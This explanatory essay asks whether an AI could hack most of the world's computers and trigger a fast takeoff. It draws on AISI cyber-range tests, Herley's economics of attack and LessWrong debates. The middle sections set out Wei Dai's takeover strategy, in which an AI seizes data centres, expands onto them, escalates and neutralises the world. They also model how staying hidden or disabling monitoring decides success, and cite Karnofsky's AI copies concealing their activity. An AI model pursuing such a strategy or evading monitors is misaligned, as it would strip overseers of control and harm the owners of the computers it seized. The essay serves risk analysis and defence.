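# Could a specialised AI hack most of the world's computers, and would that cause a fast takeoff?

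## The question and the terms it needs

Hacking means making a computer do what its owner forbids. Hackers do this by exploiting mistakes in software, using stolen passwords, or tricking somebody who already has access. In the year to August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on such attacks, received 1,831 reports of them and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

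AI systems have lately become good at finding and using mistakes in software. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, sees a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* quotes his reason, which is that attackers can now find and use long-tolerated weaknesses on a far larger scale. He does not think AI has produced new ways to attack. If so much software contains mistakes, and an AI could find and use them much faster than people do, could a single AI take control of most of the world's computers?

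The answer matters for how fast AI itself might advance, because a developer's computing power limits how many copies of a system it can run and how large an experiment it can try. Developers normally get more computing power slowly, by raising money, buying chips and putting up buildings. An attacker could skip these steps by taking over other people's computers. Captured compute is computing power that an attacker controls without its owner's consent. An AI might set off a sudden jump in AI ability if it captured a large part of the world's computing power within days and could use it to improve AI. Both conditions are necessary, since an attacker might control a hundred million phones and find them useless for AI research.

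### One flaw, from mistake to fix

Suppose a company sells software for print servers, the machines that collect documents from everyone in an office and send them to the printers. One of its programmers writes the code that reads a document's title, sets aside memory for 200 characters, and forgets to make the program check that the title fits. This mistake is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is an error in software that lets someone make it do what its owner forbids. The program ships with the flaw, and no one notices for six years because no one writes titles that long.

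In the seventh year, a stranger sends the server an overlong title and it crashes. The stranger has found a vulnerability, but so far can only use it to stop people from printing. To take control of the server, the stranger must work out how to make the extra characters run as instructions and get past the protections that operating systems have against this. The work may take an afternoon or several months, and sometimes it fails. If it succeeds, the result is an exploit, a working input or program that takes advantage of the vulnerability.

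A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to prepare a fix. Installing every available update therefore doesn't protect a customer against it.

Eventually a technician at one customer spots odd traffic and tells the company. The company adds the missing check and sends out a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability. The flaw also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It is now an n-day, a publicly known flaw that usually has a patch but still affects every unpatched machine. Those machines are in more danger than before, because anyone can compare the old program with the new one and work out the mistake from what changed. One office installs the patch the same night. A hospital waits five months because it cannot stop printing labels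 on a working day. A warehouse has forgotten that it owns a print server, so that machine stays vulnerable until somebody throws it away.

In the meantime someone may release a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. From one print server, the worm searches for others of the same make, uses the exploit on them and repeats the process from each. It can spread very fast because every machine it takes over joins the search. But it can only infect machines that have the flaw, so it would need exploits for other software to take over the laptops and phones in the same building. The coverage of a set of exploits is the share of all machines it can take over. How high coverage could go is one of the main points in dispute. Another is depletion, the running out of findable vulnerabilities in a program as people find and fix them. After the company fixes one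 flaw, nobody can say offhand whether ten more remain or ten thousand.

### From one machine to a network

An attacker who controls the print server has one machine, which is probably not their target. A break-in usually has several stages, and taking control of the print server is only the start.

An attacker first has to get in, and many do so without exploiting a software flaw. ITPro, citing NCSC figures, reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attacks on public-facing applications, attacks on remote access services, phishing (messages that trick people into handing over access) and misuse of valid accounts. The last two don't require a software flaw, so an estimate of what an AI could take over that counts only such flaws leaves out a good part of how attackers get in now.

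The printing program probably runs under an account that is allowed to do little besides print, so the attacker next looks for another flaw, or a careless setting, that gives administrator rights. With those, the attacker can move to other machines, for example by collecting passwords that administrators have left on the server or by abusing the trust between computers on the same network. Finally, the attacker tries to keep access by leaving hidden ways back in. A patch at this point closes the original opening but does not remove an intruder already inside.

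Someone who finds a vulnerability still has to write an exploit for it, and an exploit alone doesn't give control of a network. People who assess AI systems distinguish between these abilities. In an open letter of April 2026, the British minister Liz Kendall described finding weaknesses and writing the code to exploit them as separate tasks that had each required rare expertise, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test of an OpenAI model by the security company Irregular, groups its short exercises under three headings: attacking networks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evading detection.

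Testers who want to see the whole sequence use a cyber range, a simulated computer network for trying out attackers or defenders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs several. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes them as networks in which experts arrange machines, services and vulnerabilities into a chain of steps that begins once the attacker has access to the network. Digital Today mentions a chain of 32 stages in a test from April 2026. A range that starts this way leaves out much of the first stage, getting in from outside, and Mathur warns in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that readers of the results easily miss this. AISI intends to test attackers starting both outside and inside the network in the next version of its hardest range.

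### What "most computers" could mean

The sentence "an AI could hack most computers" can mean at least three things, and people often use evidence for one to support another.

The most modest is that an attacker could break into any one system it chose, given time to study it. In December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every completed run. The network had strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh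 of the NCSC as saying the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise "any hardened organization". He added that the simulated network may well be more secure than many real ones.

A stronger claim is that an attacker could eventually break into most systems, which could follow from the modest claim if the attacker repeated the attack enough times. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If every network were as open to attack as that one, and nobody reacted, a million break-ins would cost about $168 million, and an attacker with enough computing power could run them at the same time. Those assumptions are generous to the attacker. Even if the campaign eventually reached more than half of all computers, the attacker might control only a small share of them at any one time, because owners wipe, patch and replace their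 machines while the attacker moves on to others.

The claim that matters most for a sudden jump in AI is that an attacker could control most systems at the same time. To do this, the attacker would have to spread faster than defenders can notice, warn each other and disconnect. It would also need exploits for many different kinds of software ready in advance, since the first break-ins would put everyone else on guard. Breaking into one network, even a well-hardened one, is weak evidence that an attacker could do this.

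The word "most" is also ambiguous, because its meaning depends on what one counts. Suppose a country has a million devices. People at home own 900,000 of them, mainly phones. The country's 10,000 organisations own 99,000 office computers, and two of those organisations also run data centres with a combined 1,000 AI servers. A home device has one unit of computing power, an office computer has two, and an AI server has 5,000. Three attackers would then score as follows.

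| What the attacker takes | Share of devices | Share of organisations | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every home device | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| One office computer in each of 6,000 organisations | 0.6% | 60% | 0.2% |
| Every AI server | 0.1% | 0.02% | 82% |

Each of them has taken "most" of something. The figures are made up, but the pattern holds wherever a few sites contain much of the computing power. An attacker who wants computing power for AI would gain more from two data centres than from every phone in the country. For that purpose, the ability to break into a chosen system, which is the modest claim, may matter more than the number of devices captured.

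### Kinds of AI and kinds of takeoff

A specialised AI is a system built or trained mainly for one kind of task, in this case hacking. A general-purpose model is trained for many kinds of task, including hacking. Both Astra models are general-purpose. The two categories overlap because people can train a general-purpose model further for a single job. This is easiest with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's controls. ITPro, citing the NCSC, reports that Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining open models for intelligence work instead of building their own from scratch.

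The difference between a specialised AI and a general-purpose model matters most after a successful attack. A specialised AI might become an excellent hacker before any general-purpose model did, and might then capture many computers without being able to do anything sophisticated with them. A general-purpose model with the same hacking skill could also try to use the computers to improve AI.

A fast takeoff is a rise in AI capability so quick, over days to months, that society cannot respond while it happens. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) contrasts it with a slow takeoff, in which AI passes very gradually from below human intelligence to above it. Some forecasters instead call a takeoff fast if world output doubles within one year without having first doubled within four. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* separates two ideas that people often confuse: discontinuous progress,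 which breaks suddenly from the earlier trend, and very fast progress, which can still be continuous. Hacking matters to the debate mainly as a possible cause of a sudden break. An argument from 2019 relies on a threshold effect, in which an attempt to seize the world's computers that falls slightly short might gain almost nothing, while a slightly better one might gain a great deal.

### An argument on LessWrong in 2014

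The dispute predates the AI systems that now make it pressing. On 9 July 2014, a member of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the future of AI, posted a link to *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a poll of AI experts by Müller and Bostrom (2014). The discussion began with takeoff speeds. By one commenter's count, only 15 of the 163 respondents to the relevant question thought it more likely than not that AI would greatly surpass humans within two years of matching them.

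The discussion turned to hacking when a sceptic quoted Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Muehlhauser had written that once somebody connects a superhuman machine to the internet, "it will be everywhere moments later". The sceptic called this claim extreme. Several others, at least one of whom claimed expertise in computer security, thought it close to obvious. Ordinary criminals already ran botnets, networks of hijacked computers, the largest of which had as many as 30 million machines. They argued that an AI could do its thinking and prepare its exploits before going online, after which only its connection speed would limit it. One of them estimated that an attacker with a suitable zero-day could control most networked computers within a few minutes. The sceptics doubted that any attacker could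 have enough exploits, for enough kinds of software, ready in time.

The disagreement was partly about what "moments" meant. Some who defended the word said they would accept minutes or hours, and the sceptic who started the dispute conceded that days might be possible. One participant pointed out that taking control of a machine is faster than moving an AI onto it, so an AI might control millions of computers long before it could run across them. Nobody could test these claims at the time, because no AI system could carry out even a simple break-in on its own.

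Three positions have since emerged. The first is that an AI whose hacking skill passed a certain threshold could seize most of the world's computers and use them to become even more capable. The second is that weaker AI attackers will come first and take the easy targets while defenders use similar systems to patch the rest, so no single AI will ever face computers as vulnerable as today's. The third is that attackers already have enough security flaws to exploit, and an AI that found many more would still face the limits that hold attackers back today.

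## The case that hacking could give one AI most of the world's computers

The belief that a single AI could seize most of the world's computers combines two claims. The first is that breaking into computers has always taken skilled people, who are scarce, so an AI that could do their work cheaply would expose machines that nobody had bothered to attack. The second is that an AI could use each computer it captured to capture more, faster than anyone could stop it. Writers often treat these as one claim, but someone can accept the first and reject the second.

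### Why most insecure computers go unattacked

In 2010 close to two billion people used the internet. Many neglected even basic security measures, yet attackers seemed to harm only a small fraction of them each year. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research tried to explain this in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, and developed the answer in terms of profit in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley 2016). An attacker who wants money will keep going only if the average attempt, counting failures, earns more than it costs.

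Spammers and worm writers can reach a second million people with almost no extra effort, but attacks of that size are easy to notice, so they alert defenders and attract competitors. Most other attacks take some work on each target, so a thousand targets take about a thousand times as much work as one. There are also too few attackers to target every user. Herley calculated that internet users would outnumber even two million attackers by a thousand to one.

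Attackers must also guess who is worth attacking. Suppose one person in 10,000 would yield a profit, and an attacker breaks even if one attempt in 20 pays off. By Herley's formula, the attacker needs a visible trait that is 500 times more common among the profitable people than among everyone else. Few such traits exist, so most people who would be profitable to attack are never attacked.

Cheap labour changes this calculation, even if it is no more skilled and the target's defences stay the same. If a dental practice would pay a $20,000 ransom and one attempt in 40 succeeds, the average attempt brings in $500. A criminal who pays a specialist $4,000 for a week's work on each attempt would lose $3,500 on average, and so would leave dentists alone. If an AI could make the same attempt, with the same success rate, for $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the simulated Zero Energy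 network, the criminal would make $332 on average.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that AI could make it profitable to attack less popular software. Writing an exploit costs about the same whether ten people use a program or ten million, so attackers have concentrated on popular programs. If AI makes exploits cheap, attackers can also profit from niche web services, devices with built-in computers, and programs that hardly anyone maintains. An attacker who gets in through one of these may then reach better-protected systems connected to it. Cheap AI labour would also let criminals tailor an attack to each victim, for example by searching stolen files for the most valuable material. The paper argues from incentives and does not measure how many such systems an AI could take.

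Skilled attackers have also favoured prestigious targets. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Thomas and Erin Ptacek (2026) recall that top exploit writers once studied how computers draw fonts, a dull subject, because the knowledge helped them break into web browsers. Nobody put the same effort into routers, printers or hospital equipment. The Ptaceks write that "a scarcity of elite attention" protected such machines, and that businesses came to rely on this. An AI does not get bored, and anyone can run a hundred copies overnight. Many of the neglected machines are also slow to fix, because somebody has to drive to the site to install the update.

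People who know the field agreed with the Ptaceks about the direction of change but not its extent. A friend at a large software company expected layered protections to keep flaws hard to exploit even once they were easy to find. Another researcher pointed out that experts have never written down many of their techniques, so an AI may not have learned them. The Ptaceks worry less about Chrome, iOS and Android, whose makers have money, expert staff and automatic updates.

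That exception matters to anyone who wants computing power, because cheap attack labour exposes neglected machines first, and the owners of large computing centres have more reason than small businesses to pay for security. But an AI that wanted the computers themselves would avoid a problem that limits criminals. Herley found that turning access into money is often harder than getting in. The owners of a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010, for example, apparently earned only $2.7 million from it. An AI that kept the computers for its own use would not need to find a buyer, collect a ransom or launder money.

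### Wei Dai's argument from August 2019

The claim about growth got its clearest statement from Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019). Dai proposed that AI ability would jump at the moment when the following strategy became likely to work:

1. The AI takes over somebody else's computing centre by hacking or phishing.
2. It expands into that centre, so that it runs on more hardware than before.
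3. With its increased abilities it does the same to other centres, starting with the least secure and working up to the best defended.
4. It defends what it holds and works out how to take over or neutralise the rest of the world.

Because of the third step, each break-in could make the next one easier. An AI that can break into only the weakest data centre today might be able to break into a stronger one tomorrow, because the captured computers let it run more copies of itself or think longer about each problem. The argument fails if captured computers add very little to an AI's ability.

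Dai called the strategy all-or-nothing because an AI just good enough to succeed takes everything, while one that is not quite good enough gets caught after one or two centres and people shut it down. The AI or its owner can foresee being caught, so hardly anyone tries, and the few who do fail quickly.

The thread contrasts hacking with hardware overhang, another supposed cause of sudden progress, in which plenty of cheap computers already exist when somebody writes the right software. A slightly worse program would arrive slightly earlier and get slightly less out of the same machines, so progress could still be smooth. One participant objected that the right software might depend on a single insight, which a program either contains or lacks. Hacking doesn't depend on such an insight, because its threshold comes from the risk of getting caught.

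Parts of the idea were older. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, noted that a digital mind could copy itself onto any hardware it had, and could get more by buying it or by hacking. Sotala roughly estimated how many copies hacking would allow, starting from Folding@home, a project in which 290,000 volunteers' computers performed about 10^15 calculations a second. The largest botnet in the studies Sotala used had 350,000 machines, which at the same rate per machine would perform about 1.2 × 10^15. If personal computers became a hundred times faster, the botnet would perform 1.2 × 10^17, enough to run 12,000 copies of a mind that needed 10^13 calculations a second.

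This estimate depends almost entirely on the last figure. Sotala also cites other guesses of what a mind requires, ranging from 10^11, which would let the botnet run 1.2 million copies, to more than 10^18, which would be too much for the whole botnet to run even one copy at full speed.

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, added evidence about speed. They noted that the Slammer worm infected more than 90% of the machines vulnerable to it within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines within half an hour. Because the percentage covers only vulnerable machines, Slammer shows how fast an attacker can use an exploit, but not how many computers an exploit can open. Neither paper spells out Dai's third step, in which captured machines help the AI break into better-defended ones.

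The philosopher Nick Bostrom had listed hacking as one of six "superpowers" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary by Katja Grace, an AI would use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure and to escape human control. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if the AI substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. In his example, the AI first improves itself until it is vastly more intelligent, and only then escapes and takes over. In Dai's scenario, by contrast, the AI becomes more capable by hacking, so hacking helps cause the takeoff.

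Dai's version therefore doesn't require an AI that is superhuman at everything. In reply to Dai, Kaj Sotala suggested that people who looked only for a superintelligence might miss a "dumb" AI that had just the "crucial capabilities" needed for a takeover. He said these could include enough hacking skill to start a snowball effect. This is the strongest reason to worry about a specialised AI. But besides exploits, the AI would need the ability to run itself on unfamiliar machines and stay hidden.

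In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky assumed AIs with only roughly human abilities and based his argument on their numbers. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He also had the impression that reasonably competent people can find many security holes in most places, so copies running on a company's servers might find enough of them to hide what they were doing. In this scenario, the AI's owner has already supplied a great deal of computing power, and hacking mainly helps the AI keep it and gain more.

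### How sharp the threshold is

One participant in the 2019 thread wondered whether an AI could take over a second computing centre before anyone noticed it had taken the first. A simple model assumes that the AI has the same probability p of taking over each centre without anyone noticing in time to stop it, that the attempts are independent, and that a single failure ends the campaign. If the AI must take over n centres, it then succeeds with probability p^n.

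An AI that must take 20 centres succeeds about once in a million campaigns at p = 0.5, 12% of the time at p = 0.9, and 82% of the time at p = 0.99. Dai described this pattern, in which a moderately good attacker has almost no chance and a very good one will probably win. The p needed for a likely win rises with the number of centres. If the AI had to take 200, even p = 0.99 would give it only a 13% chance.

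The Zero Energy test doesn't reveal p, because no security team was watching and p counts only the takeovers that go unnoticed.

The model's assumptions are also doubtful. It treats attacks on different computing centres as independent, but many centres run the same software, so one flaw might open all of them. In the extreme case, the AI takes every centre if it takes the first, so its chance of taking them all is p, the same as its chance of taking one. Similarly, Lohn (2026) argues in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that when copies of a worm repeatedly attack one target, they usually all succeed or all fail, because each tries the same thing.

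The assumption that p stays constant conflicts with Dai's argument, in which the AI becomes more capable as it grows. If each success halved the chance of failure at the next centre, an AI with a 50% chance of failing at the first centre would have a 25% chance of failing at the second and a 12.5% chance at the third. This assumption favours the attacker, because Dai's AI leaves the best-defended centres until last. The table gives the chance of taking all 20 centres under each assumption.

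| Chance of taking the first centre | Independent attempts, constant p | Each success halves the next chance of failure | One flaw opens every centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 29% | 50% |
| 90% | 12% | 81% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 98% | 99% |

Growth and shared flaws help the attacker a lot, but they also make the threshold much less sharp. If growth works as well as in the middle column, an AI with a 50% chance of hacking the first centre has a 29% chance of taking everything, and somebody reckless might well try that. The more easily a campaign can grow, the less reason there is to expect everyone to wait until an AI is almost sure to succeed. Dai's argument is most convincing if growth helps enough to make a takeover possible but not enough to give mediocre attackers a fair chance too.

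A failed campaign may also be followed by others. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers a single target with n layers of defence, each of which fails with probability p. If defenders who stop one campaign cannot prevent others from starting, the chance that at least one of N campaigns succeeds is 1 − (1 − p^n)^N. The same formula can be applied to computing centres by treating each centre as a layer. With p = 0.5 and a million independent campaigns, the chance that at least one campaign compromises every centre is 61% for 20 centres, but only about one in a million for 40. Lohn's main result is that defenders can offset an enormous increase in the number of attacks by adding a few independent layers.

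Lohn also considers attackers that learn, so a layer stays broken once they get past it. In one example, a target has 15 layers, each layer takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. Whenever defenders catch an attacker, they repair everything that attacker broke. Under these conditions, 100,000 separate attackers have less than a 5% chance of breaching the target even once.

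The example is very sensitive to the detection rate. Lohn calculates that doubling the rate from 5% to 10% would cut the chance of a breach to roughly one in a hundred million. By the same formula, halving it to 2.5% makes at least one breach almost certain. So a more careful model does have a sharp threshold, and an attacker's ability to stay hidden can determine which side of it the attacker is on. The reassuring result also holds only if the layers are independent. An AI that disabled the monitoring system on its first day would not face a fresh 5% risk of detection at every later attempt.

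A sharp threshold in skill need not make the AI's overall chance of success jump suddenly. With 20 independent centres, that chance rises from 10% to 90% as p rises from about 89% to 99.5%. To make that improvement, the AI has to cut its failure rate at each centre about twentyfold, from 11% to 0.5%. This would take more than four years if AI developers halved the failure rate every year, and just under nine months if they halved it every two months.

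How much people noticed during those months or years would depend on whether anyone tried. An AI with p = 0.9 would take about eight of the 20 centres on average before somebody caught it, and a few such failures would give the world a clear warning. Dai expects few attempts because they would usually end badly for the attacker. In that case, skill could improve gradually and in full view, and the first serious campaign would still come as a shock. A commenter in the thread doubts this restraint, because some AIs may be much less cautious than people and gamble on poor odds. Another objection, that slightly weaker AIs would already have taken the easy targets, is the basis of a rival position.

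### Hanson's forecast of cheap hacking without a takeover

The economist Robin Hanson accepts almost all of the claim about labour. In *The Coming Hackastrophe* (2026), he writes that programmers have known for decades how to make fairly secure software, but companies were usually in too much of a hurry to do it. The resulting holes did limited harm because finding and using them took people so much work. AI systems can now do that work far better, and Hanson expects many AI companies to have such systems within a year or two and the tools to become widely available after that. Security experts told him that finding and using holes in insecure software is much easier than patching them.

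Hanson expects that within a few years attackers will be able to hack most software cheaply, perhaps for a few years, but he does not predict that an AI will seize the world's computers. Criminals would hold software companies to ransom, and customers would stop trusting their products. Companies and app stores would offer fewer programs and remove features from the rest. Meanwhile, developers would use AI to help rewrite their code to safer designs, though slowly at first, because little secure software exists for AI to learn from. Hanson says he doesn't know how badly this would affect electricity, cars or payment systems.

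Readers disagreed about how bad the hacking would get. One said their firm was making plans to operate for months without internet-connected PCs and was setting aside some offline machines. Another thought Hanson had overlooked how AI can help defenders before the code is fixed, for example by monitoring huge volumes of traffic and blocking intruders before they do serious damage.

Hanson's forecast contains no takeoff, though he doesn't think AI must progress slowly. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he had earlier suggested human-level AI might make the economy double in months instead of years, and that he saw this mainly as an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution. He doesn't expect one AI's hacking to cause such rapid growth.

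Dai imagines one AI that crosses the threshold before anyone else and stays quiet until it is too strong to stop, while Hanson imagines many attackers getting similar tools at about the same time. Some of Hanson's attackers demand ransoms, which reveals their attacks. If owners responded by disconnecting machines and abandoning software, an AI trying to capture computers quietly could reach fewer of them.

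## The case that weaker attackers and better defences come first

Wei Dai's argument depends on an AI becoming able to hack most of the world's computers while they are still as easy to break into as they are today. People who hold the gradual view think this won't happen, because AI systems improve in steps. They expect criminals and governments to use each new system to exploit the easy vulnerabilities, and defenders to use it to fix them, before a stronger system arrives.

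Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, briefly made this argument in a 2018 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He said a developer could not send a human-level AI onto the internet to take over every computer, because "much dumber AIs" would already have taken over the easy ones. The developer would also have only a small lead over rivals with systems almost as good. A participant in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* raised the same argument with Dai, attributing it to Christiano from memory.

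A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense could still be quick and dangerous. He meant perhaps two years between AI having very large economic effects and AI doing everything, and he expected catastrophic risks from AI before it reached human level. A great many computers might still be hacked, but by many different attackers.

Defenders, states and criminals all had AI hacking tools while AI was still far from able to take over most computers. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, 2025) lists examples from a single summer. The company XBOW reached the top of the American leaderboard on HackerOne, a site for reporting vulnerabilities, after its AI found more than 1,000 in a few months. Ukrainian officials discovered Russian malware that used a language model to write its commands during an attack. Anthropic stopped a criminal who had used its model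 Claude to break into networks, choose which data to steal and decide how much ransom to demand. However, Schneier, Adkins and Evron warn that AI could tip the balance completely towards attackers.

### Captured computers and repaired ones

Christiano spoke of computers that other AIs had already taken over. An intruder who wants to keep a machine has a reason to fix the vulnerability they used, since rivals could use it too. But a stronger AI could take the machines from the intruders, which might be easier than breaking into each one. If ten gangs each controlled 30 million computers, an AI that wanted all 300 million might only have to break into the ten systems the gangs used to control them.

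The argument is more convincing if attacks lead owners to repair their machines, which happens only when somebody notices the attack. A ransom demand is hard to miss, but a spy can copy a company's email for two years unnoticed, leaving the opening in place for other attackers. Governments also buy knowledge of flaws and keep it secret, so several attackers may know about a flaw for years before the software's maker does.

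Repairs can also be too narrow. Elsewhere in the 2019 thread, a commenter argued that people would see smaller AI failures before catastrophic ones, understand the cause and fix it, but expected others to doubt whether people would fix the cause or just apply a "bandaid". A software company faces that choice after an attack. It can block only the exploit that the attacker used, or it can search the rest of its code for similar mistakes and fix them, which takes longer but leaves far fewer vulnerabilities for later attackers.

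### What happened with fuzzers

Defenders have been through a smaller version of this change. A fuzzer is a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes, which often reveal vulnerabilities. When people began using fuzzers on a large scale, some people feared that attackers would find flaws faster. Attackers did find flaws faster, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic staff describe a general-purpose model that proved unusually good at hacking. But fuzzers also became standard equipment for defenders. Projects such as OSS-Fuzz now use them to protect important open-source programs, whose code anyone can read.

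Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course. They think defenders will gain more in the long run, because they can use the models to fix mistakes before releasing code. They also warn of a "tumultuous" transition, in which attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release models carelessly.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this order of events. *How important is AI hacking as LLMs advance* quotes a 2019 finding by Garfinkel and Dafoe that growing investment favours attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high. For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each have an independent chance x of finding each one. The defender immediately fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only flaws that it finds and the defender misses. The probability of this is x(1 − x) for each flaw.

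| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

If attackers and defenders are equally good at finding flaws, better tools help the attacker until each side finds half of them, and help the defender after that. But an attacker who needs only one flaw loses little until both sides can find nearly all of them. This calculation underestimates defenders by assuming that the two sides find flaws independently. Two people using the same AI would tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searched first would leave fewer for the attacker. The calculation also underestimates attackers by assuming that defenders fix flaws immediately, which nobody does.

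The history of fuzzing also shows that software can still contain flaws after one tool has found all the flaws it can. FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, is among the most thoroughly fuzzed. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in it that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed since 2010, though Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit. They also ran the model on about a thousand projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection and graded the worst crash it could cause in each on a scale of one to five. Two earlier Anthropic models had each reached level three only once. Mythos Preview reached level five, full control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets.

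Carlini and colleagues say that almost all the trivial mistakes in such heavily checked code are gone, which supports part of the gradual view. But each better tool seems to reveal flaws that earlier tools missed, and defenders have to find them before attackers do.

### New software and old

Whether defenders can do that depends on the software. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, longtime computer security writer Schneier (2026) is deliberately optimistic but still expects old and new programs to fare differently.

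Schneier expects defenders to have the advantage in new software. A developer can use AI to find flaws and remove them permanently before anybody installs the program. He also expects people to have AI write small, single-purpose programs, which they may delete after use. An attacker usually can't get a copy of such a program to study, and a flaw in it exposes only one organisation's machines. But AI systems still wrote a lot of insecure code in April 2026, so the defenders' advantage depends on that code becoming more secure.

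Many internet-connected cameras, cars and factory controllers run old software that no security team looks after, and some cannot receive patches at all. Finding a flaw in one of these devices helps an attacker much more than a defender, who may be able to do little except watch the traffic and block attacks before they reach the device. However, these devices have little computing power for an AI to capture. Widely used programs that still have a maker are easier to protect because the maker can write patches, but large organisations test each patch before installing it, in case it breaks something. Schneier is less confident that AI will be good at repairing software than at finding flaws, because a repair takes a broader understanding of the program.

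Schneier expects that once AI has cleaned up the obvious flaws, those that remain will be subtle and therefore more valuable. He thinks attackers will hoard them, then use them either sparingly, to avoid notice, or quickly and widely, before anyone can patch them. Removing the obvious flaws could therefore leave fewer openings but concentrate them among the best attackers, which would support Dai's side.

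### Would there be any warning?

If Dai is right that almost nobody attempts a takeover below the threshold, the world might not get a series of small ones to learn from.

But the gradual view doesn't require failed takeovers. A criminal who wants a ransom from one company has no reason to wait for an AI that could conquer every data centre, and the fear of being caught attempting a takeover does little to deter ordinary theft. The criminal may well use the same flaws as Dai's AI would, and if the owner responds by fixing them, neither can use them. Incautious AIs might add more small, revealing failures, but also more danger.

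Ordinary crime gives defenders poor practice against some steps in Dai's plan. Criminals choose profitable targets, and they have little use for steps such as running a large AI on somebody else's servers without the owner noticing. Defenders could become very good at stopping ransom attacks and still have no practice at stopping that.

The participant who raised Christiano's argument noted that it also fails if AI is already progressing in sudden jumps, because there may then be no slightly weaker system to take the easy targets. But Dai's argument would be circular if it relied on such jumps, since hacking was supposed to explain them. It could partly avoid this circularity if a developer got moderately ahead for some other reason, such as a better training method that it kept secret, and hacking then turned that lead into a very large one.

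### How big a lead would be too big

The size of the lead determines how many flaws only the best system can find. Suppose that AI progress makes 1,000 more flaws findable every month, that the best system is two months ahead of everyone else's, and that owners need six months to fix a flaw once defenders can find it. The best system can use 2,000 flaws that nobody else can find. It can also use 6,000 that others can find but owners haven't yet fixed, although it has to compete with other attackers for those. With a one-year lead, it could use 12,000 flaws that nobody else can find.

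Giving defenders the best system first has the opposite effect. If they had a two-month head start and repairs still took six months, attackers with the same system would find 4,000 open flaws instead of 6,000. Anthropic tried this by offering Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers before anyone else. After about a month of testing, software makers had fully patched less than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model found. That figure comes too early to show how long repairs take, partly because Anthropic had people check serious findings before reporting them, but it does show that a head start of a few weeks achieves little by itself.

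The steady rate of 1,000 a month is also doubtful. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. An increase like that could make many months' worth of openings usable at once. Even the gradual progress Christiano describes might be too fast for repairs to keep up. In a rough illustration, he imagined AI going from learning about as well as a crow to taking over scientific research in about a year.

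Some sceptics of takeover stories argue that a general-purpose AI would not have a large lead in hacking, because thousands of tools built only to find flaws would long before have found any new way into common software that it could find. This is plausible if the specialised tools are as large and as well trained as the general model. But a developer can spread the cost of a general model over many uses, and so may afford a much bigger one. Carlini and colleagues report that nobody explicitly trained Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

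In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Christiano gave a different reason to expect small leads. He thought progress would be steadier if it depended mainly on computing power, because chipmaking is a mature industry that nobody can speed up overnight. If clever ideas mattered more, an AI that automated research could make progress much more abrupt. But if progress depends mainly on computing power, stolen computers are also worth more, so an AI that did have a large lead would gain more from Dai's strategy.

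### What the gradual view predicts

If the gradual view is right, several things should happen:

1. AI-assisted attacks do growing and visible damage well before any system could take over most computers. The view would be in trouble if the first serious AI attack were also a global one.
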